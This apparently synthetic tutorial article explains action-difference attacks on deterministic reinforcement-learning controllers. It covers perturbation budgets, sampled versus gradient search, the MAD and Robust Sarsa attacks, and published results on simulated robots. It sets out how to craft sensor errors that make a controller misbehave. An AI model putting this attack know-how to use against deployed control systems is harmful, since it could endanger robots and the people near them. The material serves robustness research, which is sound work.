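# Action-difference attacks on deterministic policies: searching for the observation error that changes an action most

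## Policies, observation errors and the largest change in action

An action-difference attack tests a learned controller by adding a small error to its sensor readings. The attacker picks the error that changes the controller's output most. Researchers run these attacks partly because someone could tamper with the signal between a sensor and a computer. The more ordinary reason is that real sensors are always slightly wrong, and an engineer may want to know how much an error within the sensor's tolerance could change the controller's output.

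The controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

### A robot with seventeen readings and six motors

*Walker2D*, one of the field's standard test problems, is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, it has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, connected by six hinges. The *state* is the robot's complete physical condition at one instant. The *observation* is the list of 17 numbers that the controller receives: the torso's height, seven angles, the torso's forward and vertical speed, and seven angular velocities. The observation omits only the robot's horizontal position, so it is nearly the same as the state, and papers usually write s for both.

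Every 0.008 seconds the controller outputs an *action*, six torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. The simulator then computes a *reward*: 1 point for being upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. The torque penalty hardly matters, since running all six motors at full power subtracts only 0.006 points. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, and ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian (57 degrees). The *return* is the total reward of the episode. A robot that walks steadily at 2.4 metres per second collects about 3,400 points, and one that falls at the same speed after 200 steps collects about 680. An attacker who wants to lower the return should therefore try to make the robot fall early.

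A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. A *deterministic policy*, written π(s), gives exactly one action for each observation, whereas a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution and draws the action from it. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a widely used method for training deterministic policies. They wanted to avoid choosing from a fixed set of torques, because an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and fine control needs far more settings.

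DDPG trains two neural networks, a *critic* and an *actor*. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the critic's slightly discounted estimate for the next state. The actor is the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) gives the actor's update as the product of two derivatives, that of the critic's estimate with respect to the action and that of the action with respect to the actor's weights. Each update shifts the weights in the direction that raises the estimate. After training, the actor runs without the critic. DDPG is more than ten years old, but recent papers still build on it, including *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025).

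### The adversary changes the reading and leaves the robot alone

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the attack its standard formal setting. At each step, the adversary reads the simulator's true state s and gives the policy a substitute, s′. The policy computes the torques π(s′), and the simulator applies them to the body in state s to determine the reward and the next state. They give the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position. The error doesn't change where the car is, but the planned route may lead it into a wall.

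An observation error can therefore do harm only by changing the action. If π(s′) equals π(s), the robot moves exactly as it would have without the error. This is the basic argument for measuring an attack by the change in action.

A policy with steady actions isn't necessarily a good one. Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy world of three states and two actions in which the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 in every state. An adversary who can report any state as any other cuts that value to 0. A policy that tosses a coin in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores the observation.

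*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by what the attacker alters, which can be the observation, the action before it reaches the motors, or the physics of the environment, such as the surface of a road or the distribution of a robot's mass. An action-difference attack alters only the observation.

### What a budget of 0.05 means

An adversary with no limits could report a robot lying on its back, and the result would teach nobody anything. The usual limit is a *perturbation ball* around the true observation, whose radius ε is the attacker's *budget*:

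B(s) = { s′ : |s′ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

This set is a cube, despite its name. For the walker it has 17 dimensions and 131,072 corners, and the adversary may change every reading by the maximum allowed amount at once.

A single ε for all 17 readings makes little sense when some are in metres and others in radians per second. Lillicrap and colleagues had rescaled the inputs in training because mixed units made it hard for a network to learn. Zhang and colleagues also rescale the readings before they attack, dividing each by its standard deviation in data that the undefended policy produced with no adversary present. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), who study policies trained from recorded data in *RORL*, explain that normalisation spreads the attack budget uniformly over the dimensions of the observation.

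Hugging Face's model page *Decision Transformer model trained on medium trajectories sampled from the Gym Walker2d* lists the standard deviation of each reading in one set of recorded walks. With these figures, the effect is easy to work out for the walker.

| Reading | Standard deviation | Error that a normalised budget of 0.05 allows | An unnormalised 0.05, as a share of the standard deviation |
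|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 0.123 m | 6 mm | 41% |
| Thigh angle | 0.115 rad | 0.006 rad (0.3°) | 44% |
| Forward speed | 1.24 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 4% |
| Angular velocity of the left foot | 5.59 rad/s | 0.28 rad/s | 0.9% |

With normalisation, every reading may be off by up to a twentieth of its usual variation. The same budget applied to raw readings would permit a drastic error in the height of the torso and a negligible one in the speed of the foot.

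The standard deviations come from a particular policy's behaviour. A policy that keeps its torso at a nearly constant height will have a small standard deviation for height, so a budget of 0.05 will allow an error of fewer millimetres. Budgets from studies that normalised with different data therefore aren't strictly comparable.

The attack is also less realistic than its error limits of six millimetres and a third of a degree suggest, because the adversary can choose new errors at every step. The height reading can be 6 millimetres too high at one step and 6 too low at the next, 0.008 seconds later. That change alone would imply a vertical speed of about 1.5 metres per second, yet the reading for vertical speed can be off by no more than 0.04. A policy that maps a single observation to an action cannot detect this contradiction, because it has no memory of earlier readings. Real sensor noise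 might occasionally produce similar errors, but they would not coincide with the worst moment of every stride.

### The objective

For a deterministic policy the attacker's problem at each step is

maximise ‖π(s′) − π(s)‖ over all s′ in B(s)

The bars denote Euclidean length, and the length of the change in action is called the *action difference*. If the error moves the torque at one knee from 0.3 to 0.7 and leaves the other five torques alone, the action difference is 0.4. Each of the walker's six torques lies between −1 and 1, so the largest possible action difference is √24, or about 4.9, which occurs when every torque changes from one extreme to the other.

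The expression doesn't include reward, the robot's physics or what happens next. The attack looks for a large change in action at each step separately, regardless of the consequences. Zhang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect that this would also reduce the return. They proved that the worst adversary's damage to a policy's value can't exceed a constant times the largest distance between the policy's action distributions on true and perturbed observations. The distance they used is total variation, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap.

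That measure breaks down for a deterministic policy because all the probability sits on one action, so even slightly different actions have no overlap and count as completely different. Zhang and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise of spread σ to each action. For small differences, the distance between the two noisy distributions is roughly proportional to ‖π(s′) − π(s)‖ / σ. Strictly, the theorem then covers the noisy policy rather than the deterministic original. It also gives only an upper bound, so keeping the action difference small everywhere limits the damage, but a large difference doesn't necessarily cause much damage.

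### What the attacker has to know

Any attacker in this setting must be able to read the true observation and overwrite it before the policy acts. The other requirements depend on how the attacker searches for s′.

*Sampled search* draws candidate errors at random, runs the policy on each and keeps the one with the largest action difference. It needs only the policy's outputs, so it works even if the attacker has a copy of the policy but can't inspect it. *Gradient search* improves a candidate step by step using the derivative of the action difference, which ordinarily requires the network's architecture and weights. An attacker without them can estimate the derivative by slightly raising and lowering each input and observing the output, which Xiao and colleagues say takes 2n queries for n inputs. Each estimate therefore takes only 34 queries for the walker, but 56,448 for a policy that takes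 four images of 84 by 84 pixels.

An attacker who tries to lower the return directly also needs a critic. This attack usually searches for the s′ that minimises Q(s, π(s′)), the estimated return from taking the misled action in the true state. Yang and colleagues therefore give this attacker access to the policy and the value function, whereas the action-difference objective uses only the policy. The critic may be hard to obtain because the deployed robot doesn't use it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a badly trained critic doesn't give the attacker a correct direction to follow.

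### From joystick moves to joint torques

The first attacks of this family targeted policies that play video games. Earlier work had shown that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried the same on policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). They used the fast gradient sign method, which takes one derivative and moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by its sign. Their attack already targeted the action rather than the score. It lowered the weight on the policy's top-weighted move, on the assumption that a well-trained policy gives the most weight to good moves.

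On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. One grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so storing the picture in that format removes an error this small. This makes the result more striking as a fact about neural networks but less serious as a practical threat, because the attacker would have to change the pixel values inside the software, after the camera has produced the image. Huang and colleagues also computed errors on one policy and applied them to another that they had trained separately for the same game. These errors did less damage, but often still a lot.

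Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, added a comparison with random errors, which later studies repeat as the *random attack*, a single error drawn without any selection. In Pong, random noise of up to 0.02 barely affected the policy, while gradient-chosen errors of 0.001 and 0.005 succeeded. Kos and Song also varied when the errors occurred. Errors in every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, had little effect. About 120 errors per episode had far more effect when they were limited to frames that the policy's value estimate rated highly, typically just before a point. The number and size of the errors were much the same, so the difference must come from when the policy went wrong. The action-difference objective does not account for this timing.

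In Atari games, the policy picks one joystick move from a short list, so the action difference can take only two values, 0 if the move stays the same and 1 if it changes. Huang and colleagues found that a policy that picks the highest-scoring move has a derivative of zero for almost every input, because a small change to the input usually leaves the move the same. They had to substitute a smooth version of the scores to get a search direction. However, the smooth scores can shift a lot without changing the move. If an error lowers the probability of the preferred move from 0.9 to 0.55 and raises its only rival's from 0.1 to 0.45, the policy still makes the same move. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore maximised the lead of the best rival move over the original one, which is positive only when the move has changed.

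Qu and colleagues also explained why a change of action may stand in for a loss of reward. If the original action was optimal, changing it should lower the total reward. But trained policies are rarely optimal, and several actions may be equally good, which weakens the argument. Kos and Song noticed that Pong's six joystick moves have only three distinct effects, so some changes of action don't reduce the reward.

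With continuous actions, the measure is how far the action moves rather than whether it changes. Almost any error shifts the walker's torques a little, so we cannot prove that they stay exactly the same. At best, we can prove an upper bound on the action difference within the ball, called a *certificate*. The harm from a given difference also varies more. If the torque changes by 0.4 on a leg in mid-swing, the effect may disappear at the next step, but the same change on the leg that carries the weight may make the robot fall.

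Work on continuous control soon followed the Atari studies. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mandlekar and colleagues made early use of single-step gradient attacks in training simulated controllers in 2017, and Pattanaik and colleagues used a stronger multi-step attack that relied on the critic in 2018. Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference (MAD) attack doesn't need the critic. It uses noisy gradient steps to search for the largest change in action.

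## Sampled search on a policy that can be solved by hand

To run a sampled search, the attacker does the following at each time step:

1. Compute the action π(s) for the true observation s.
2. Draw N errors δ₁, …, δ_N. In the usual version, each reading gets its own random error, spread evenly between −ε and ε.
3. Add each error to s and run the policy on all N perturbed observations in one batch.
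4. Measure the action difference ‖π(s + δⱼ) − π(s)‖ for each of them.
5. Give the policy the perturbed observation with the largest action difference.

The simulator then moves the robot on from its true state, and the attacker starts again with fresh draws.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) ran almost the same loop against DDPG policies and called it the naive attack, but they scored each candidate with the critic and kept the one with the lowest estimated return. Yang and colleagues draw 50 errors per step when they attack a policy, and 10 or 20 when they train one to resist. The search adds little time because a graphics processor can run a small network on 50 observations almost as quickly as on one.

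The search returns the largest action difference among the draws, which may be well below the largest in the ball. The attacker usually doesn't know the true maximum for a neural network, and so can't tell how much the search has missed. A few lines of algebra give the maximum for a linear policy.

### One motor and seventeen equal weights

Take a policy with a single motor, whose torque is a weighted sum of the readings:

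a = w·s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d

An error δ changes the torque by w·δ, whatever the true observation is. To make the change as large as possible, the attacker pushes every reading to its limit in the direction of its weight, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. In symbols, the best error is ε·sign(w), as Pattanaik and colleagues note, and the largest action difference is

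ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

With 17 readings, a weight of 0.1 on each and a budget of 0.05, the maximum is 0.05 × 1.7 = 0.085.

A random error usually changes the torque by much less than the maximum because the contributions of its components partly cancel. Each component is uniform between −ε and ε, so its variance is ε²/3. The components are independent, so the variances of their contributions add, and the change in torque has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖/√3, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. In the example, this is 0.012. The random attack makes a single draw with no selection, so the average size of its change is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 11% of the maximum.

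Sampled search keeps the best of 50. The sum of many independent errors roughly follows a bell curve, and the largest of 50 such values, ignoring their signs, averages 2.51 standard deviations. The search therefore finds an action difference of about 0.030, or 35% of the maximum. For d equal weights, the share is

2.51 / √(3d)

The √3 appears because uniform draws leave most readings well inside their limits. An attacker can avoid this by choosing an error of +ε or −ε for each reading with equal probability. Every candidate is then a corner of the box, the variance of each error rises from ε²/3 to ε², and the share becomes 2.51/√d. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced a gradient-free attack on image classifiers that also keeps its candidates on the boundary of the ball to use nearly the whole budget.

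The table gives the average share of the maximum that 50 draws find when all weights are equal. Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg, and Ant is a simulated robot with four.

| Readings | Example | Uniform draws, by formula | Corner draws, by formula | Corner draws, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Hopper | 44% | 76% | 72% |
| 17 | Walker2D | 35% | 61% | 59% |
| 111 | Ant | 14% | 24% | 24% |
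| 150,528 | Colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The exact figures come from the distribution of coin tosses. They are a little lower for short observations because a bell curve overstates how often a sum of only 11 or 17 terms takes an extreme value. Correcting for this also lowers the uniform figure for 11 readings to 43% and doesn't change the others after rounding.

Corner draws are the better choice for this policy, but in a non-linear one they can miss the error that changes the action most. If a height error of 2 millimetres changes a network's action a lot and one of 6 hardly changes it, a search that tries only 6 will miss the larger change. An attacker who doesn't know the policy's shape could draw half the candidates from the corners and half from the interior.

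The falling shares in the table reflect a general result about high dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the best-chosen error, measured by Euclidean length, to change a linear classifier's label. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to other kinds of ball, including the box. They also showed that it holds for non-linear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input, and their estimates predicted the behaviour of deep image classifiers well. They didn't test any controllers, but their results give some reason to expect the linear calculation to be a fair guide to neural policies when the budget is small.

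### How rare a nearly perfect draw is

The number of draws needed to solve the problem depends on the chance that a single uniform draw reaches 90% of the maximum on the 17-reading policy.

Write each error as ε(1 − 2uᵢ), where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the reading falls short of its upper limit. The errors then add up to ε(17 − 2Σuᵢ). This sum is at least 90% of 17ε when the 17 shortfalls total no more than 0.85. The points that satisfy this condition form a small pyramid in one corner of the 17-dimensional unit cube, and its volume is

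0.85¹⁷ / 17! ≈ 0.063 / (3.6 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶

That is about 2 chances in 10¹⁶. The opposite corner, where all the errors are negative, doubles the chance. An attacker who tested a million draws per second would still wait about 90 years on average.

Corner draws do far better here. The two corners where all the signs agree reach the maximum, and the next best reach 15/17 of it, or 88%. Each draw therefore has a one in 65,536 chance of passing 90% of the maximum. At a million draws per second, the search would find one of the two best corners almost at once. But with 111 readings instead of 17, the chance of hitting one of them is below one in 10³³ per draw.

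Smaller improvements also take many more draws. With uniform draws and 17 readings, the best of 10 draws reaches about 26% of the maximum, the best of 50 reaches 35%, and the best of 5,000 reaches 52%. The best error for a linear policy is the same at every step, so the attacker could also keep the best error found so far and compare it with each new batch. At 50 draws per step, a full episode of 1,000 steps would yield the best of 50,000 draws, which would still reach less than 60% of the maximum.

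Gradient search has no such difficulty with this policy. The derivative of the torque with respect to the readings is the weight vector w. One step of size ε in the direction of its signs gives the error ε·sign(w), which produces the largest possible change in torque for that ε, whether there are 17 readings or 150,528.

### When one reading carries all the weight

Now suppose that the policy ignores 16 of its readings and responds only to the torso's height. The action difference is then proportional to the error in that single reading. Its size is a random number spread evenly between 0 and the maximum, and the best of 50 such numbers averages 50/51, or 98%, of the maximum. Adding more ignored readings makes no difference. With corner draws, every single draw reaches the maximum. (The 2.51 formula does not apply here, since one uniform error is nothing like a bell curve.)

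Most policies will lie between these extremes. Under Franceschi and colleagues' analysis, the gap between random and best-chosen errors in a box depends on the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This ratio is √d when all d weights are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. For weights pointing in a random direction, it approaches 0.80√d as the number of readings grows. For a linear policy with 111 random weights, 50 uniform draws would therefore find about 17% of the maximum action change, compared with 14% for equal weights. Uneven weights help the search much only when a few readings dominate.

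This makes a sampled score hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the largest action difference found in 50 draws is 0.030. The true maximum might be 0.085 if the policy spreads its weight over 17 readings, or 0.031 if it relies on one.

The score can rank two policies in the wrong order. With a budget of 0.05, a policy that puts a weight of 1 on the height reading and none on the rest has a maximum action difference of 0.05, and the search finds 0.049. The equal-weight policy has a maximum of 0.085, but the search finds only 0.030. Sampled search therefore makes the equal-weight policy look smoother, although a capable attacker could move its action much further. This ranking is reasonable for ordinary sensor noise, because random errors cancel in the equal-weight policy, but it is wrong for an adversary who knows the weights.

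### What fifty draws guarantee

One statement about the search holds for any policy, however irregular, and for any number of readings. Imagine ranking all possible random errors by their action difference. Each draw has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. The probability that at least one of 50 independent draws does so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

An attacker who wants 99% confidence needs 90 draws.

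The guarantee compares the winner only with other random errors, so it doesn't show how close the winner is to the maximum. The top 5% of errors begins at only 27% of the maximum on the equal-weight policy with 17 readings, and at 0.3% for the colour image. A policy's action could also change drastically in a tiny region of the ball, and 50 draws would almost certainly miss a region that made up a billionth of the volume.

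A search, whether sampled or gradient-based, gives only a lower bound on the maximum action difference. Zhang and colleagues say this of their own gradient method and warn that the bound may be far below the maximum. Finding a large difference therefore proves that the policy is sensitive to small errors. If the search finds only a small difference, the policy may be smooth or the search may have been weak, and only a certificate can rule out a larger change.

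### Why the search must not start at the true observation

The usual gradient search for this problem is *projected gradient ascent*, which moves the perturbed observation back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) recommends methods of this type when the attacker can't differentiate through the robot's physics and so can't attack the reward directly.

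The true observation seems the natural place to start, but the search can't leave it. Most implementations maximise the square of the action difference, because it has a simpler derivative and the same maximum. For the linear policy, the square and its gradient are

L(δ) = (w·δ)²  and  ∇L(δ) = 2(w·δ)w

At δ = 0, the factor w·δ is zero, so the gradient is zero. The same is true for a neural network, because by the chain rule the gradient is twice the change in action multiplied by the network's derivatives, and the action has not changed at the true observation. The action difference has its smallest possible value there. Leaving out the square doesn't help, since the plain distance has a sharp point at zero and no derivative there.

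For the linear policy, any small displacement that changes the torque slightly solves the problem. If w·δ is positive, the gradient points along w, and a full-sized sign step lands on ε·sign(w). If w·δ is negative, the step lands on the opposite corner, which changes the torque by the same amount. Plain gradient steps, which don't take the sign, make slower progress because the gradient is almost zero near the true observation. With weights of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, ten plain steps increase the change in torque by less than 2%.

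Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and added random noise to each gradient step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Their MAD attack starts at the true observation, where the gradient contributes nothing to the first step. For a box-shaped ball, the attack then takes the sign of the noise, which determines whether each reading moves up or down. From the second step on, the attack has a gradient to follow.

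Some later descriptions of the attack omit the random start. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives pseudocode for a MAD attack that starts from a zero perturbation and takes plain gradient steps on the squared action difference. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that act on images, does much the same with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This divergence is also at its minimum, with zero gradient, when the two distributions are identical. On a deterministic network, both procedures would return the unperturbed observation no matter how many steps they took, if followed literally. The code used in the experiments may well include a random start. When a paper reports that a policy withstood a MAD attack, it is still worth checking where the search began.

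The simplest other way to avoid the zero gradient is to start the search from a random point in the ball, or from several. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an attack that picks a random target action near the original one and takes a gradient step towards it. The distance to the target isn't zero at the true observation, so there is a slope to follow. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in a setting where the attacker alters a robot policy's stored weights and leaves its observations alone. Its attack chooses a fixed direction among the possible actions, such as every component increasing together, and pushes the action that way. On the linear policy with one motor, this gives the gradient w from the start. With several motors, the choice of direction matters, since the policy may be insensitive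 in one direction and very sensitive in another.

### Several motors at once

The walker has six torques, so the weights form a table J with six rows and 17 columns. Near the true observation, a smooth policy is almost linear, so an error δ changes the action by about Jδ. The attacker wants the error δ in the box that makes the length ‖Jδ‖ greatest.

Some corner always attains the maximum. If the error in one reading varies between −ε and ε while the others stay fixed, the length ‖Jδ‖ is a convex function of that error. Its graph never curves downwards, so its highest value on the interval is at one of the two ends. The attacker can therefore move each error in turn to an end without reducing ‖Jδ‖, finishing at a corner that is at least as good as the starting point.

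In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) observed something similar in image classification. The linearised objective there is a single number, and its maximum is again at a corner. When they ran projected gradient search to convergence on a trained, nonlinear network, most of the errors it found were still at or close to corners.

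The answer is a corner, but we still have to find which one. Each motor has its own best corner, given by the signs of its row, and these corners usually differ. Opposite corners produce action changes of the same length in the linear approximation, so a computer would have to check only half of the walker's 131,072 corners, which is practical for a single observation. Ant's 111 readings give 2¹¹¹ corners, which is too many to check.

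Gradient steps can also settle on the wrong corner. Suppose a policy has two readings and two motors, the first torque changes by 3(δ₁ + δ₂), the second changes by 2(δ₁ − δ₂), and the budget is 1. If both errors are +1, the torques change by 6 and 0, so the action difference is 6. If the errors are +1 and −1, the torques change by 0 and 4, so the difference is 4. At a starting point of (0.5, −0.4), the gradient pushes the first error up and the second down, so the search ends at (+1, −1). It stays there because the gradient at that corner still points outwards. About 31% of random starting points lead to a difference of 4 after one full-sized sign step. Using several starting points solves this, and with 20 the chance that all fail is less than one in a billion. Sampling corners works equally well in this tiny problem, because two of the four corners give the larger difference.

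### When sampling is the better choice

Gradients have a large advantage over sampling on a smooth policy with many readings. Yang and colleagues combined the two methods by taking gradient steps from 20 random starting points, which did more damage to their policies than 50 samples alone. Sampling is still useful when the gradients are missing, zero or misleading.

An attacker who can run the policy but can't look inside it has no direct access to gradients, but 34 queries are enough to estimate the derivative for the walker's 17 readings. Spending 50 queries on independent draws may therefore be a poor use of them. On the linear policy with one motor, a sign step in the estimated direction reaches the full maximum, while the 50 draws reach 35% of it.

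An attacker can also start from a random corner and flip one reading's error at a time, keeping each flip that increases the action difference. With 17 equal weights, a single pass through the readings reaches the maximum. The search runs the policy 19 times: once on the true observation, once on the first corner and once for each flip. Moon and colleagues used a more refined version of this search on images. In their comparison on 100 images, it found slightly higher values than projected gradient search, without using derivatives. Independent sampling is weak mainly because earlier results don't guide later draws, which an attacker can fix without gradients. However, the flips must run one after another, while the 50 draws fit in a single batch.

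Methods that change one input value at a time also need many queries for large images. Estimating the derivative for a 224 by 224 colour image takes 301,056 queries at every time step. *Square Attack* therefore changes whole squares of pixels at once and keeps the changes that help.

Some attackers can't make trial queries to the policy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives the attacker only recordings of the task done safely. The attacker trains a substitute policy on them, searches for errors on the substitute, and sends the best one to the real controller. Any search method works on a substitute, but the action difference measured there may not match the one on the robot.

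When a policy changes its action in steps, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient search has no direction to follow. For example, a controller that rounds its readings to the nearest tenth gives the same action for a range of inputs and then jumps. Huang and colleagues found the same problem with policies that pick the highest-scoring joystick move. A random draw can still find a jump by landing on the other side of it. Some defences create such steps on purpose, so anyone evaluating them needs a search that doesn't depend on derivatives.

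Misleading gradients are harder to notice. Replacing each reading sᵢ in the equal-weight policy with sᵢ + 0.001 sin(10,000 sᵢ) adds a fine ripple that changes the action difference by at most 4% of the maximum. But the derivative with respect to each reading now ranges from −9 to 11 times its old value, and at a typical observation it has the wrong sign for 47% of the readings. A sign step from the true observation therefore ends at an almost random corner and finds about 20% of the maximum on average. Fifty uniform draws still find 35%, because they measure the action at points away from the true observation, and the ripple barely affects those measurements.

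Real networks can behave like this by accident or as a side effect of a defence, and researchers call this *gradient masking*. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests attacks on defended image classifiers, random search avoids the problem. The paper also reports that Square Attack outperformed gradient-based attacks on several benchmarks, even though those attacks had full access to the network. Running both gradient search and random sampling is therefore a useful check. On a smooth policy with many inputs, a well-tuned gradient search should easily beat 50 samples. If the samples find the larger action difference, something is probably wrong with the gradients or how the search starts.

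## Five simulated robots attacked in 2020

Zhang and colleagues introduced the MAD attack in 2020 to keep a poor critic from making a fragile policy look robust. They tested MAD and a second new attack, which trains its own critic, on DDPG policies for five simulated robots. Both attacks had the same budgets and targeted the same policies, so comparing their results can show how often a large change in action also greatly reduces reward.

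### Noisy gradient steps inside the ball

The general version of MAD is for policies that draw their actions from a probability distribution. It maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions for the true and the perturbed observation. If the distribution is Gaussian, with mean π(s) and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, this amounts to maximising

(π(s′) − π(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s′) − π(s))

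The inverse covariance gives more weight to the motors that the policy controls precisely. If the torque at the knee normally varies by 0.1 and the torque at the hip by 0.5, the same change counts 25 times as much at the knee. A DDPG policy has no such variation, so Zhang and colleagues replace Σ with the identity matrix. This reduces the expression to the squared action difference, in which all motors count equally.

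The search starts at the true observation and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the derivative of the squared action difference with respect to each reading.
2. Add Gaussian noise to each derivative.
3. Move each reading by a fixed step η, up or down according to the sign of the result.
4. Return any reading that has left the ball to its nearest limit.

The policy then receives the last observation that the search reached, even if an earlier one changed the action more.

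The step size limits how much this search can find. In training, Zhang and colleagues take five steps of ε/5. The first step is random, so about half the readings start in the wrong direction. A reading that starts at −ε/5 and then takes four steps back ends at 3ε/5 instead of ε. On the linear policy with 17 equal weights, the search would reach 84% of the maximum on average if the noise had no effect after the first step, still far more than the 35% reached with 50 uniform draws.

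The noise setting is also worth checking before reimplementing the attack, because the paper describes the parameter β inconsistently. The formula treats β as an *inverse* temperature, so a smaller β means more noise, but the training settings give β = 0.00001 and call it a temperature. With the walker's step of 0.01, the formula then gives noise with a spread of about 4,500, which would swamp almost any gradient and make every step random. If β is a temperature, the spread is about 0.045, which seems much more likely to be the intended value.

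### Robust Sarsa trains its own critic

The usual critic-based attack follows the derivative of Q(s, π(s′)) towards a perturbed observation s′ that makes the policy choose a bad action in the robot's true state s. Zhang and colleagues corrected an error in the version by Pattanaik and colleagues, which used the derivative of Q(s′, π(s′)) and so searched for an observation that describes a bad state, even if the action it triggers is not bad in the true state.

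Their second attack, *Robust Sarsa*, takes its name from an older learning algorithm that uses sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. The attacker runs the finished policy, records what happens and trains a new critic to make this error small:

[r + γQ(s₊, a₊) − Q(s, a)]²

Here r is the reward, s₊ and a₊ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The policy no longer changes, so the critic has a fixed target.

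"Robust" refers to an extra penalty on the critic, equal to the largest squared change in Q(s, a) when the action moves slightly. Without this penalty, the critic may have narrow dips where the estimated return falls sharply but the true return doesn't. A gradient search would end in such a dip and return a harmless action. The attacker trains critics with several penalty strengths and keeps the one whose attack lowers the robot's return most.

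The penalty made the Sarsa attack much more damaging on some robots. Against the undefended policies, it lowered the return under attack from 1,362 to 606 on Hopper, from 1,000 to 92 on the pendulum, and from 700 to 336 on Ant. It made almost no difference on Walker2D (951 without the penalty and 959 with it), and on Reacher the attack did slightly more damage without it.

Robust Sarsa requires more access than MAD, because the attacker has to watch the policy run for many episodes and record the rewards.

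### Returns of the undefended policies

Zhang and colleagues trained 11 policies per robot with identical settings, for two million steps each. For each robot, they reported the policy with the median return under the strongest attack.

Ant, Hopper and Walker2D earn reward mainly by moving forwards. InvertedPendulum is a cart with a pole hinged on top. Its only motor pushes the cart left or right, and the robot earns one point for each step the pole stays up, with a maximum of 1,000. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that must bring its fingertip to a target. Its reward is a penalty for effort and for distance from the target, so a perfect return would be close to zero.

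The table gives the mean return over 50 episodes and, after the ±, the standard deviation between episodes. The budgets are in standard deviations of each reading.

| Robot | Readings | Budget | No attack | Random | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 111 | 0.2 | 1,487 ± 850 | 1,473 ± 795 | 180 ± 200 | 336 ± 283 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,302 ± 762 | 3,086 ± 1,006 | 2,745 ± 1,073 | 606 ± 124 |
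| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 0.3 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 92 ± 1 |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.5 | −4.37 ± 1.54 | −8.71 ± 2.42 | −27.67 ± 5.32 | −21.74 ± 5.14 |
| Walker2D | 17 | 0.05 | 1,870 ± 1,418 | 1,828 ± 1,456 | 1,564 ± 1,405 | 959 ± 1,001 |

On Ant, MAD removed 88% of the return, while random errors of the same maximum size removed 1%. The number of readings probably explains part of this gap. On a linear policy with equal weights, a single random error produces on average 4% of the largest possible action change when there are 111 readings, and 14% when there are 11. MAD also did more damage than Robust Sarsa on Ant and Reacher, without using information about reward.

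On the other three robots, MAD reduced returns much less than Robust Sarsa did. It removed 17% of Hopper's return, 16% of Walker2D's and none of the pendulum's, while Robust Sarsa removed 82%, 49% and 91%. Walker2D's loss under MAD may be due to chance. The difference in means is 306 points, but its standard error is about 280 because the undefended robot's returns varied so widely. Hopper's loss of 557 points is clearer, with a standard error of about 190, although random errors alone lowered its return by 216 points.

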